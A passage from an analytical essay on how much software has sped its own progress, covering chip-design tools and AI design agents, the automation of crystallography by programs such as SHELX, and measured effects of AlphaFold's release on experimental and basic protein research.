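Yudkowsky also thought the size of the team mattered. If a group creates only 1% of the progress it uses and takes the other 99% from the outside world, a 50% improvement in its own work improves the total by only 0.5%. In his example of a failed UberTool, a 50% boost leads to a further 10% and then 1%, which is a loop gain of 0.2 followed by 0.1. He thought the outcome would be different if the tool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of the designers' work.

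Engelbart's project is a single case, and losing its funding would have ended it whatever its loop gain was. The semiconductor industry is a better test of Hanson's explanation because it had the money and large community that Engelbart lacked. Its progress was fast for decades but didn't run away, and a lack of small improvements from many people can't be the reason. Yudkowsky's explanation fits better, since human engineers remained part of the process throughout, although the growing difficulty of the work would have had the same effect.

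The two explanations lead to different expectations about AI that can replace the engineers. In Yudkowsky's account, replacing them removes the fixed part of the loop. In Hanson's, a single project would still lack the thousands of small improvements that a whole industry supplies, unless it could run enough copies of the AI to make them itself. The chip industry's record doesn't show which account is right, because its software never replaced the engineers.

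### AlphaChip

Some companies now use AI to design the hardware that AI runs on, which makes the loop more direct. In 2021 a Google team described a program, later called AlphaChip, that decides where to put a chip's macros, the large ready-made blocks such as memories. The program places them one at a time on a grid, then receives a score based on estimated wire length, density and congestion. It learns by trial and error, through reinforcement learning, to produce layouts that score better. The team claimed that in under six hours the program produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics".

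AlphaChip is a narrow tool, and whether it works better than older narrow tools is still in dispute. A 2022 study inside Google claimed better results from simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and accepts fewer bad ones as it runs. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) give the critics' account of the rest of the dispute in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. When these critics first reported that annealing and human experts beat Google's method, members of the Google team objected that the critics had skipped pre-training (practice on other chips), used too little computing power, possibly stopped training too soon, and tested the method on outdated manufacturing processes.

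Cheng and colleagues then repeated the tests with Google's own pre-trained model from August 2024, twice the suggested number of training rounds, and circuits for 7-nanometre processes. Annealing and human experts still did better and used much less computing power. The critics also point out that Google's original paper showed that pre-training improved only the running time and the estimated score, not the quality of the finished chip. They say that neither the paper's data nor its code was fully available as of November 2025.

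The critics have a stake in the outcome too, and they tested public circuits, not the confidential chips on which Google says it uses AlphaChip. Their case is still stronger, because other people can rerun their tests. If they are right, AlphaChip added little or nothing to the loop gain that design software already had. Google's account would mean that AlphaChip greatly sped up one step of chip design but left the others as slow as before, including verification, which takes half of project time.

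### AlphaEvolve and the agents of 2026

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is broader than AlphaChip because it can work on any problem whose solutions a computer can score. Gemini, a general language model, proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and Gemini then builds on the best versions. DeepMind reported that one result, a better way to schedule jobs, recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Another sped up a calculation used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future Google AI chip.

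The reported savings are valuable at Google's scale, but they imply a small loop gain. For the gain to reach one through training time alone, the 1% saving would have to improve the next Gemini enough for it to find 1% more savings than it would have found anyway, but 1% more training barely changes a model.

Newer agents attempt the whole design. Krishna, Krishna and Chin report in *Design Conductor* (2026) that their company's agent, which uses leading general models, turned a 219-word specification into the finished layout of a simple processor in 12 hours without human help. They compare the processor's speed to that of a 2011 Intel Celeron. The company's follow-up paper, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), acknowledges that this agent was closer to a tireless implementer than "a true designer", and that the models may have seen similar open-source processors in training. It reports that the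 new version completed a more original design, an accelerator for running AI models, in 80 hours. In another project, *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote and tested the circuits, but a human set the goals, suggested directions, approved the work and decided when to stop.

Success on a chosen example doesn't show how often agents succeed. In *IC-Atlas*, Wong (2026) gave six agents 33 design tasks that ran from specification to layout, and checked the results independently. Only 25.0% of the final digital designs and 35.2% of the analogue ones met the requirements. Agents often failed to foresee how a choice at one stage would affect another, lost a working version while trying to improve it, or found a fault they couldn't repair.

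Specialised systems may still have an advantage on single steps. In *Evaluating AI Agents for Industrial-Level Chip Floorplanning* (2026), the Nova-Silicon Team compared its own specialised system with general agents at placing 99 macros on an industrial chip. An engineer's earlier layout scored 91.88 out of 100. The specialised system averaged 57.97 over eight layouts, and the best general model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 31.17 over four. The ranges overlapped, since GPT-6 Astra's best layout scored 64.75 and the specialised system's worst scored 39.01. The result is only suggestive, because the test covered one chip and the company promoting the specialised approach also devised the scoring. The gap between the engineer and every AI system is more informative, although the engineer's time and cost are unknown.

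Many of these products are narrow in purpose but depend on general models. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that Synopsys, a large vendor of design software, plans to release seven specialised agents by the end of 2026, which will work alongside its customers' own models. An agent like this can improve because someone else has trained a better language model, even if nobody has learned anything new about chip design, so it is a poor test of how far narrow tools can go by themselves.

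OpenAI's first chip comes closest to a case of software speeding up its own improvement. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that it and the chipmaker Broadcom had taken Jalapeño, a chip for running language models, from initial design to factory handover in nine months. OpenAI believes this is the fastest development of any high-performance chip of its kind. It says its models accelerated parts of the work, and describes a "flywheel" in which better hardware leads to better models, better products and more revenue to reinvest. By August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, the chip was running in OpenAI's laboratories, and the company claimed better performance per watt than Nvidia's GB200 and GB300.

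OpenAI also attributes the nine-month timeline to Broadcom's expertise and close cooperation between hardware and software engineers, and it doesn't estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. If the work would otherwise have taken 18 months, and manufacturing, testing and installing the chips takes another 12, then AI and these other factors together would have shortened each round of the loop from 30 months to 21, making it about 1.4 times as fast. The loop gain would still depend on how much the new chip improves the models and how much those models improve the next chip.

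## What did software change in crystallography?

Software made small-molecule crystallography routine. By 2015, a program could usually turn a good set of X-ray measurements into a structure with little help from its user. Software never made chip design routine, because designers always had bigger chips to design. Protein crystallographers also have powerful programs, but most of the proteins they start on never yield a usable crystal.

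### How a crystal gives a structure

A crystal consists of identical boxes of atoms, called unit cells, stacked in three dimensions. Its electrons scatter X-rays, and in certain directions the scattered waves from all the cells reinforce one another. Each of these directions produces a spot on the detector. Crystallographers call the spot a reflection and label it with three whole numbers, h, k and l.

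Every reflection corresponds to a wave of electron density running through the unit cell. Adding up the waves gives the density ρ at any point (x, y, z), and the atoms are where the density peaks:

ρ(x, y, z) = (1/V) Σ |F(hkl)| cos[2π(hx + ky + lz) − φ(hkl)]

V is the volume of the cell, |F| is the amplitude (height) of each wave, and φ is its phase, which fixes where its crests lie. The amplitude can be calculated from the brightness of the spot, but the detector does not record the phase. The sum is useless without the phases, and recovering them is called the phase problem. The chemist George Sheldrick noted in *SHELXT* (2015) that measuring phases directly was still rarely practical.

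Crystallographers can't find the phases by trying every combination. If the crystal has a centre of symmetry, each phase is either 0° or 180°, so they only have to decide whether to add or subtract each wave. Even then, 30 reflections allow about a billion combinations, and a small molecule usually gives thousands of reflections.

Patterson methods start with a map that can be calculated without knowing the phases. It uses the squared amplitudes, with every phase set to zero, and shows the vectors between atoms instead of the atoms themselves. A cell with 50 atoms has 2,450 such vectors, and many of them overlap. Heavy atoms still stand out because the height of a peak depends on the product of the two atoms' electron counts. Two bromine atoms (35 electrons each) give a peak about 34 times as high as two carbon atoms (6 each). The crystallographer locates the heavy atoms, calculates the phases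 they would produce alone, and combines those phases with the measured amplitudes to make a rough map of the structure. This map shows some of the lighter atoms, and including them in the calculation gives better phases for the next map.

Direct methods find the phases without a heavy atom. They use the fact that electron density is never negative and is concentrated in atoms, which limits the values the phases can take. Suppose the reflections (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 3) are strong and have phases of 40° and 70°. If (3, 3, 3), whose labels are the sums of theirs, is also strong, its phase is probably near 110°. A program gives trial phases to a few strong reflections, derives the rest from many such relations, and scores how well they all agree. It repeats this with other trial phases, then draws a map from the set with the best score.

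Proteins are usually too large for direct methods, and their crystals too disordered to give the data these methods generally need, which must be fine enough to separate individual atoms. Molecular replacement instead takes its first phases from a model, which can be the known structure of a similar protein or, now, a predicted structure. A program rotates the model until its internal vectors fit the Patterson map, then moves it around the cell until the amplitudes it would produce best match the measured ones. The phases of the placed model, together with the measured amplitudes, give a map that shows where the real protein differs from the model. But the borrowed phases can make the map resemble the model even where the model is wrong.

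If there is no similar structure, crystallographers put heavy atoms into the protein. These slightly change the brightness of the reflections, and crystallographers use the changes to locate the heavy atoms and then work out the phases of the whole protein.

### From paper strips to a push button

Dorothy Hodgkin, a British crystallographer, worked on penicillin from 1942 to 1945 and on vitamin B12 from 1948 to 1956. She photographed insulin crystals in the mid-1930s and published insulin's structure in 1969. Faster arithmetic alone would have done little to shorten the early part of that wait, because nobody had a working method of finding a protein's phases until the 1950s.

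*Busting out of crystallography's Sisyphean prison* reports Hodgkin's view, given at a conference in 1945, that crystallographers had to find the essential structure but could leave its refinement to "professional computers". Refinement means adjusting the atoms in the model until the calculated reflections match the measured ones as closely as possible. For penicillin, the map calculations ran at night on a punched-card machine that otherwise tracked ships' cargoes.

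Refinement sped up early. It took one to two days with an adding machine and a few hours with the tabulators of the 1940s. In 1955 one refinement took just over ten minutes on an IBM 701. The machine cost $300 an hour, so the refinement cost about $50.

The Oxford crystallographer David Watkin notes in *Small Molecule Computing* that some people were still solving structures by hand in 1976, although MULTAN, a program that solved them by direct methods, had been available since 1970. Also in 1976, Sheldrick released SHELX-76, which could process measurements, solve a structure by Patterson or direct methods, and refine it. In *A short history of SHELX* (2008), he recalls that the program had about 5,000 Fortran statements, and that he compressed it and five sets of test data to fit into one box of 2,000 punched cards so that he could post them to other laboratories.

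Much of the work around the program was still manual. Most laboratories estimated the brightness of spots on photographic film by eye, and users drew the contours of their maps by hand. One cycle of refinement could take several hours, longer than in 1955, presumably because crystallographers were refining larger structures by a more demanding method.

A version for minicomputers soon let users solve and refine the structure of a small molecule in a few hours or days. Before computers, this took months and sometimes years. The speedup is far larger than any in the record of chip design, and much of it probably carried over to the field, because chemists often already had their compound and its crystals, so calculation was a large part of the work.

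Later gains in speed mattered much less. The desktop computer Sheldrick used in 2007 was about 200,000 times as fast as the minicomputer, but it could save a chemist at most the few hours or days the minicomputer had needed.

Laboratories also had to choose which programs to rely on. In the 1960s and 1970s almost every X-ray laboratory wrote software, and several groups built packages that covered the whole analysis. By the mid-1990s most of these packages were falling out of use. One of them, Xtal, was carefully designed and had a 400-page reference manual that explained its calculations, but SHELX outlasted it with minimal documentation. SHELX had about 9,000 registered users in about 90 countries by 2015, according to *SHELXT*, a notice from the International Union of Crystallography. Watkin found that the software that lasted usually had simple input, a narrow range of tasks, and one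 maintainer with a secure job. He cites an estimate that maintenance accounts for 75% of a system's lifetime cost, which would explain why ambitious packages were hard to sustain.

SHELXT, released to all users around then, automated most of what remained. It first ignores the crystal's symmetry and makes a rough map by overlaying two shifted copies of the Patterson map. It then repeatedly calculates phases from the map and a new map from the phases, occasionally deleting a few peaks at random so that early mistakes don't persist. Once the phases are good, it determines the symmetry from them, assigns an element to each peak, and refines the result. In tests on several thousand structures, it found the correct symmetry in about 97% of cases. In about half of them it also placed and identified every atom correctly. Most of the other results were basically right, with errors such as a nitrogen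 in place of a carbon.

Protein crystallographers have comparable suites, including CCP4, Phenix and the SHELXC, SHELXD and SHELXE programs. These can build much of the model automatically from a first map. SHELXE traces the protein's backbone through the map, calculates better phases from the trace, and repeats. *An introduction to experimental phasing of macromolecules illustrated by SHELX* (2018) reports that an improved version mainly made fewer false traces at first, and made more correct ones only in later cycles, as the map got better.

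### How much of the gain was due to software?

Watkin reports that one benchmark calculation took 1,824 seconds on a computer from 1989, 3 seconds on one from 2005 and 1 second on one from 2010. At that rate, a day's calculation in 2010 would have taken about five years in 1989. The task stayed the same, so nearly all of this gain came from hardware.

The effects of better methods are harder to separate from those of better machines, but Sheldrick describes one fairly clear case. He discovered by accident that leaving out 30% of the peaks at random could raise SHELXD's success rate about tenfold. Starting from the Patterson map could also raise it about tenfold. Using both was not much better than using either alone, so multiplying the two gains would overstate their combined effect by a factor of nearly ten.

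New methods also let crystallographers solve larger molecules. SHELXS, in its 1990 version, was efficient for structures of up to about 100 atoms, not counting hydrogen. SHELXD later solved feglymycin, which has 1,026. But SHELXD makes many attempts, sometimes more than a million, which would have been impractical on an early computer. In 1952 Fred Ordway of the US National Bureau of Standards described a procedure that repeatedly recalculated an electron-density map and removed its negative values. His group had written the code but not yet tried it. A similar idea, charge flipping, became a successful method only after 2004. *Busting out of crystallography's Sisyphean prison* suggests that scarce and expensive computer time was one reason for the delay.

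For proteins, much of the progress came from outside computing. Electronic detectors replaced film, and synchrotrons (particle accelerators that produce very bright X-rays) allowed researchers to use smaller crystals and choose the wavelength. Gene cloning let laboratories make proteins in bacteria instead of extracting them from tissue. It also let them replace the sulphur in one of the protein's building blocks with selenium, a convenient heavy atom. *Facing the phase problem* (2023) calls this substitution a foundation of efficient large-scale work on protein structures. The method needs cloned genes, a synchrotron and good software, so the software's share of the benefit can't be separated from the rest.

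The Cambridge Structural Database, the main collection of small-molecule structures, passed 500,000 entries around the end of 2009 and a million in 2019. It grew by about 7% a year over that period, when calculation was already fast. By then, Watkin thought, crystallographers had become "the slowest link". Programs could easily confirm that a structure matched the expected one, but when it was nearly right they were poor at finding the error, which a chemist could often see at a glance.

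*PredPPCrys* counts 82,146 protein structures from X-ray crystallography in the Protein Data Bank (PDB) in August 2013, or 88.3% of the archive's proteins. *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank* (Michalska and Joachimiak, 2021) reports that yearly deposits rose from 2,814 in 2001 to 10,819 in 2016. That is a 3.84-fold increase in 15 years, or 9.4% a year, and more money and better equipment contributed to it, as well as software.

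Deposits also grew faster than knowledge of new kinds of protein. Chandonia and Brenner (2006), in *The Impact of Structural Genomics*, counted how often someone solved the first structure in a protein family. The rate rose through the 1990s, then held at about 20 families a month from 1999, while total deposits kept rising. Outside the large programmes, more than 70% of the protein parts solved in the previous ten years came from proteins whose structure was already known. Many of these repeats were useful, since biologists often want to see a protein with a drug bound to it.

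Coronaviruses are an extreme example. Researchers produced about 20 structures of proteins from the first SARS virus between 2003 and 2007, and more than 1,200 from SARS-CoV-2 by early 2021. SARS-CoV-2 makes only about 30 proteins, so most of the 1,200 must be repeat structures of the same proteins. Far more people were also working on SARS-CoV-2 than on the first virus.

### Most proteins never became structures

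In the late 1990s several countries started structural genomics programmes, which aimed to cover as many protein families as possible by solving protein structures in bulk. *Structural genomics*, a BioCentury trade article from that period, put the usual effort at two years and more than $100,000 per structure. The programmes recorded what happened to each protein they tried, so their records show where the work failed.

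The table gives three counts from the Seattle Structural Genomics Center for Infectious Disease. *Structural genomics of infectious disease drug targets* (2011) covers all the centre's targets up to then. *Combining Functional and Structural Genomics to Sample the Essential Burkholderia Structome* covers one group of bacteria up to October 2012, and *Naegleria fowleri* (2021) covers an amoeba that infects the brain.

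| Stage reached | All targets, 2011 | *Burkholderia*, 2012 | *Naegleria*, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene cloned | 4,178 | 675 | 133 |
| Soluble protein | 2,376 | 450 | 82 |
| Purified | 1,483 | not given | 64 |
| Crystallised | 726 | 170 | 29 |
| X-ray structure | 226 | 68 | 19 |
| Structures per cloned gene | 5.4% | 10.1% | 14.3% |

Some of the apparent failures were targets still in progress, or ones the centre dropped when someone else solved a similar protein. Even so, the big losses came before any calculation. Of the 29 amoeba proteins that crystallised, 19 gave a full set of measurements, and all 19 became structures. Better software could have saved time on those 19, but it would hardly have increased the number of structures. If twice as many purified proteins had crystallised and the later success rates had stayed the same, the centre would have solved twice as many structures.

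The cost of each structure fell. The largest American programme, the Protein Structure Initiative (PSI), began in 2000. In *The Protein Structure Initiative, Five Years Later*, its director, John Norvell, put its results at 1,200 structures for $270 million, or $225,000 each. Chandonia and Brenner calculated an average of $211,000, but $138,000 for the year to January 2005 and $67,000 at the most productive centre. They compared these figures with $250,000 to $300,000 for ordinary laboratories, an estimate with no published method.

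The PSI also chose smaller proteins. After adjusting for size, Chandonia and Brenner estimated its recent costs at 66% to 85% of the traditional ones, so a dollar bought about 1.2 to 1.5 times as much. That estimate may be too favourable, because outside collaborators paid for some of the work. Chandonia and Brenner also belonged to one of the PSI's centres. But the PSI's costs included heavy spending on equipment that had yet to pay off. Its advantage was clearer for new protein families, which cost it about $1 million each, compared with $1.5 million to $5.5 million elsewhere. Much of that difference came from choosing unfamiliar proteins. Ordinary laboratories could use much of the same software, so none of these ratios measures what software contributed.

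The best traditional laboratories did as well when cost is measured per protein chain. Thomas Steitz's group, which solved the structure of the ribosome's large subunit, spent about $166,000 per structure. Its structures contained an average of 12 different protein chains, so each chain cost about $14,000.

The Scientist's *Structural bio meeting folds* reports that the crystallographer Zygmunt Derewenda objected to the PSI's low cost figures, by then $87,000 at its four best centres. He pointed out that getting from a gene to a structure was still expensive because crystallisation remained so unpredictable, even if getting from a crystal to a structure had become cheap.

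Interpreting the structures became a problem too. *TOPSAN* (2010) reports that when solving a structure took many months, researchers used that time to study what the protein did. The new centres often solved structures of proteins whose function nobody knew. Of 104 structures they deposited in 2001–2002, 34 still had no publication in November 2005, compared with 6 of 104 from other laboratories. The centres' structures had a median of 4 citations, compared with 11.5 for the others. Citations measure attention more than value, and the first structure in a family may prove useful much later. But solving structures faster didn't produce explanations at the same rate.

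### Few users understand the calculations

*Busting out of crystallography's Sisyphean prison* concludes that crystallographers handed their drudgery to computers from the 1940s to the 1980s, and have since also handed over much of the scientific thinking. In practice, this means relying on the judgement of whoever wrote the program. The article warns that few users really understand the calculations they run every day. It argues that unless enough people keep taking programs apart and rebuilding them, the knowledge inside will become as inaccessible as the method of building the Great Pyramid.

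Old code is often hard to learn from. To save memory, Sheldrick left comments out of his earliest programs and reused the same variables for different purposes. Chemistry World's *From code on a Titan to becoming the titan of crystal structure* calls the result "utterly impenetrable". Many of the people who wrote small-molecule software were retired or close to it by 2007, and a British project called Age Concern was trying to move their methods into a shared library. Watkin suggested testing students by asking them to remove certain reflections from a data file and write out the rest in the correct format. He thought most students now lacked the skills to do such things themselves.

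The immediate risk is that users will accept a wrong structure or give up on a good crystal. Sheldrick thought the biggest danger of SHELXT was that inexperienced users would assume it was always right. In one of his examples, the program tried the correct symmetry but mislabeled manganese as calcium in that solution, so a wrong symmetry scored better. An experienced crystallographer would have known that the highest symmetry is almost always correct in such cases. Automatic checks on published structures catch some of these errors, but nobody has measured how many get through.

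Wrongly giving up on data is harder to detect, because nothing gets published. *How to use DIALS to process chemical crystallography 3D ED rotation data* (2025) describes measurements made with electrons instead of X-rays. The 2014 version of SHELXT could solve the structure from them, but the 2018 version could not. The researchers suspected that this was because the newer version rejects a symmetry if the reflections forbidden by that symmetry are too strong. After they corrected their estimate of a detector setting, both versions found the structure.

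## What happened to research on proteins after AlphaFold?

AlphaFold 2 made predictions of protein structures free to download, when determining a structure in the laboratory could take months or years. Biologists still determine structures by experiment about as often as before. The clearer changes are in how they get from measurements to a structure, and in how much basic research they do on proteins that previously had no known structure.

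### From sequence to structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a particular shape. Working out the order of the amino acids from DNA is cheap, and databases now hold hundreds of millions of sequences. Fewer than 0.1% of these proteins have had their shape determined by experiment.

AlphaFold 2 takes in a protein's sequence, aligned position by position with the sequences of related proteins from other organisms. Differences between the sequences give clues to the protein's shape. If the amino acid at position 30 has a positive charge in some species and a negative one in others, and the amino acid at position 85 nearly always has the opposite charge, the two probably touch in the folded protein. The program can also use the structure of a similar protein as a template, but it does almost as well without one. DeepMind trained it on experimental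 structures from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), and then on its own most confident predictions for sequences with no known structure (Mohnen and Gans, *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, 2026).

AlphaFold produces a three-dimensional model of the protein, with a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. Where the score is above 70, the predicted path of the chain is usually reliable. Stretches that score below 50 often have no fixed shape. Proteins with few known relatives tend to score lower because the program has less information about them.

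Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested prediction programs every two years on proteins whose structures experimenters have solved but not yet released. Its main score, out of 100, roughly measures the share of amino acids that a prediction places close to their true positions. The assessors had long treated 90 as equivalent to an experimental result. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that the winners' average rarely exceeded 40 up to 2016. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached nearly 90 in 2020. John Moult, who founded the contest, said the problem was "in some sense" solved.

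### A sudden release

In July 2021 DeepMind published AlphaFold's code and about 365,000 predicted structures, including those of almost every human protein. A year later the database covered more than 200 million proteins.

The release of AlphaFold 2 is an unusually clean natural experiment. Most research software improves gradually, so there is no sharp before and after to compare. AlphaFold 2 surprised even specialists, and everyone got its predictions at the same time, for free. It also does one well-defined task, so it is fairly clear which work it might replace.

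The release gave biologists much more new information about some proteins than about others. Of the roughly 550,000 well-documented proteins that Hill and Stein studied, 8% already had an experimental structure, so a prediction added little for them. The other 92% went from no structure of their own to a fairly good model almost at once. Comparing the two groups gives an estimate of what would have happened without the release, which we lack for chip design and for most of crystallography.

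This comparison works for research that uses structures but not for the total number of experiments, because there is no second field of structural biology without AlphaFold to compare against. The release also came during the Covid-19 pandemic, which disrupted laboratories and led many biologists to study a single virus.

### The number of new experimental structures hardly changed

Hill and Stein counted the protein structures that researchers deposited in the PDB from January 2017 to March 2024. They left out coronavirus proteins and kept only one structure from each batch of near-identical ones, since a batch takes little more effort than a single structure. That left 61,638 structures, or about 2,100 a quarter.

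After July 2021, researchers deposited protein structures at a rate indistinguishable from the earlier one, or slightly higher. More than 60% of the structures deposited near the end of the period used measurements from after AlphaFold's release, so researchers weren't just finishing old projects. Papers reporting new structures also kept appearing at about the same rate, including in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*.

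Experimenters also did not move much towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. AlphaFold's average confidence score for the proteins they solved fell by one point, which is small compared with a standard deviation of more than ten.

The total may have stayed flat because separate changes cancelled out. Cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen proteins and doesn't need crystals, was spreading for reasons unrelated to AlphaFold. Its growth could have offset a decline in crystallography if predictions replaced some of that work in the same years. The evidence rules out a collapse or a doubling of experimental work, but not a change of a few percent in either direction.

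Crystallographers did change how they solved structures. More of them used molecular replacement, which can start from a predicted structure when nobody has solved a similar protein. Hill and Stein grouped crystal structures by how closely each protein's sequence matched any already in the PDB.

| Closest earlier match | Used molecular replacement before July 2021 | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
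| None found | just under 50% | +21 percentage points |
| Up to 33% identical | just over 70% | +12 points |
| More than 33% identical | about 90% or more | +5 to 7 points |

Some of the increase may have happened without AlphaFold, since use of the method also rose by 5 to 7 points for proteins that had always had good experimental models. Subtracting that rise leaves an increase of about 15 points for proteins with no known relative. The timing supports AlphaFold as the cause. The gap between proteins with and without a close relative (at least 30% identical) began to shrink only after AlphaFold's release, falling from about 40 points to under 10.

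Researchers' own records are more direct evidence. By early 2024, crystallographers named an AlphaFold prediction as their starting model for over half of the structures without a close relative, compared with 10% of those with one. These figures cover only structures solved by molecular replacement, and only the roughly 90% of those for which depositors reported a starting model.

Kellogg Insight's *What happens when AI transforms a specialized field overnight* says that the new tools let scientists make discoveries faster. That is probably true for crystallographers who no longer had to prepare heavy-atom versions of their protein. But Hill and Stein measured which method people used, not how long their projects took.

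Even a large saving at this step would add few structures to the total, because only 13% of the structures in the sample lacked a close relative. AlphaFold's predictions also help most after the crystal has given good data, and few projects fail that late, as the Seattle centre's records showed.

### Why experimenters didn't stop

Most protein structure experiments provide information that AlphaFold 2 wasn't built to predict. Mohnen and Gans found that 88.5% of the structures deposited between 2017 and 2025 were of proteins that already had one. Of these follow-ups, 79% showed something new about how the protein works, such as a different shape or another molecule bound to it. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape of a single chain, usually in its most typical state. Even if it had made every first structure unnecessary, it would have replaced only 11.5% of the deposits.

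A protein's typical state may not be the one a biologist needs. Many proteins change shape when they bind a drug, a metal ion or another protein, or when the acidity around them changes. An experimenter can set up those conditions and see what the protein does.

The predictions also contain errors that their confidence scores don't reveal. Hill and Stein cite a careful comparison by Terwilliger and colleagues (2024) of about 100 predictions with experimental structures. Around 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were in meaningfully wrong positions. These errors may not matter to someone who wants to know a protein's general shape, but one or two misplaced amino acids could matter a great deal to a chemist fitting a drug into a pocket lined by 15 of them.

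Hill and Stein also mention that structural biologists may carry on with these experiments past the point where the results are worth the cost, because they have spent years learning to do them and many have secure jobs. Journals still publish the structures, which is some evidence against this explanation, although editors and reviewers often come from the same field. Hill and Stein add that better predictions, or more trust in them, could still replace experiments later.

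### Basic research shifted towards proteins without structures

Most people who use protein structures never determine one themselves. Andrea Pauli's laboratory, for example, studies how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. Its members knew that an egg protein called Bouncer was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's predictions, including one for a little-known protein called Tmem81, suggested that three sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer. The laboratory then tested this experimentally and published the result in 2024.

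To find out how common such cases are, Hill and Stein used Swiss-Prot, a database whose curators link each protein to the papers that add substantial knowledge about it. They left out papers about structures and compared proteins that had an experimental structure before July 2021 ("solved") with those that didn't ("unsolved").

The two groups were very different to begin with. Between 2017 and 2020, the average solved protein had 4.83 papers and the average unsolved one 0.55. Hill and Stein therefore compared growth rates, using the model

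E[papers] = exp(α + λU + τₜ + κₜU)

where U is 1 for an unsolved protein and 0 for a solved one. The term λ captures the permanent gap between the groups, and τₜ captures whatever happened to both of them in year t. What remains is κₜ, the extra growth for unsolved proteins. A κ of 0.15, for instance, means that their papers grew by a factor of e^0.15, or 1.16, relative to papers on solved proteins.

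After the release, research on unsolved proteins rose relative to research on solved ones, by 16% if each paper counts once for every protein it covers and by 25% if only papers about a single protein count. By 2024 the relative rise was 35% to 40%.

The number of recorded papers fell in both groups, probably in large part because curators take time to add recent ones. For every 100 papers a year that the database recorded before 2022, it recorded about 61 a year afterwards for solved proteins and 71 for unsolved ones. The 16% is how much larger 71 is than 61, not growth in the amount of research. It would be the same whether AlphaFold had created new research on unsolved proteins or drawn researchers away from solved ones.

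The result depends on the assumption that both groups would have grown at the same rate without AlphaFold. They did grow at the same rate from 2017 to 2020, which supports the assumption. Hill and Stein still find an effect when they count a protein as solved if a similar one had a structure, although it shrinks to between 7% and 17% with the broadest definition. Adding coronavirus proteins makes no noticeable difference.

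A separate test compares very short proteins just above and below the minimum length for DeepMind's database. Research on those with a prediction rose about 14-fold relative to the others, but the plausible range for 2024 runs from 2-fold to 200-fold. The test therefore supports an increase but gives almost no indication of its size.

The citation data are harder to reconcile with a large effect. By 2024, papers on unsolved proteins cited AlphaFold about 50% more often than papers on solved ones, which Hill and Stein take as a sign that AlphaFold drove the shift. But only about 2% of all the papers cited it. Even if none of the papers on unsolved proteins that cited AlphaFold would have existed without it, they would explain a rise of only 2% or 3%. Either most biologists who benefited from the predictions didn't cite them, which is quite possible when people look them up in a database, or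 other causes contributed to the shift.

*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) found a similar shift using different data. It used text mining to find the genes that papers discuss and a language model to pick out the papers that use structural information. Among these papers, the share of attention going to genes without an experimental structure had been falling before 2021. By 2025 it was 5.6 percentage points above its earlier trend, a relative rise of about 22%. Papers that didn't use structural information showed no comparable shift, so a general change in biologists' interests is a less likely explanation.

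The effect on protein research as a whole depends on how much of the added work on unsolved proteins was new and how much was moved from solved ones. If each paper's credit is split among the proteins it covers, unsolved proteins accounted for about 44% of the research before AlphaFold, and research on them then rose by 22% relative to solved proteins. If that rise was all new work, the total would be about 10% higher, or 15% to 18% higher with the 35% to 40% rise seen in 2024. If it was all moved from solved proteins, the total wouldn't have changed. AlphaFold may also have increased research on solved proteins, in which case these figures are too low. Counting papers also ignores that a paper on a neglected protein may teach more than another paper on a famous one.

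### Early drug research shows no clear response

Most drugs work by binding to a protein, so an early step in finding a drug is testing which small molecules bind. Hill and Stein applied the same comparison to ChEMBL, a public database of such tests, and found no significant change for unsolved proteins.

The estimate is too imprecise to show that there was no effect. It is a relative rise of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%. That range includes an effect as large as the average one in basic research. Drug companies also do much of the relevant work, and they often don't publish it.

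If the response really is small, Hill and Stein think the reason is more likely that researchers don't know what the unsolved proteins do. A company won't spend money on finding molecules that bind to a protein until someone has shown that the protein matters in a disease, which takes experiments in cells and animals. Papers linking unsolved proteins to disease did increase after 2021, so drug work may follow. Hill and Stein doubt that biologists had already solved the proteins worth targeting. They cite an American government programme's estimate that up to 4,500 human proteins could be drug targets, of which approved drugs act on only about 15%.

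### AlphaFold's users gained more than the field

A study that Google DeepMind commissioned found much more impressive results. *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a report for the Innovation Growth Lab, tracked researchers before and after they first cited AlphaFold 2 or work that built on it. It matched them with other structural biologists who had similar publication records, fields and locations.

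Researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45% more structures to the PDB than the baseline group, and 49% more for proteins that had no previous structure. Laboratories, which the study identified by their lead scientist, submitted 27% more structures in total and 44% more for such proteins.

Part of the gap between these numbers and the flat total comes from AlphaFold users' small share of all structures. Sun and colleagues found that 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 came with papers citing AlphaFold 2. If these were all of the users' structures, and users deposited 45% more than they otherwise would have, the field's total would be only about 7% higher. An increase of that size would be hard to see in quarterly counts.

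Users can also gain at non-users' expense. Imagine 100 laboratories that each solve 10 structures a year, 1,000 in all, and share one X-ray source. Twenty of them adopt AlphaFold, which helps them win more time on the machine, and they go up to 13 structures each. The other 80 lose time and drop to 9.25. Users now solve 41% more structures than non-users, but the total is still 1,000.

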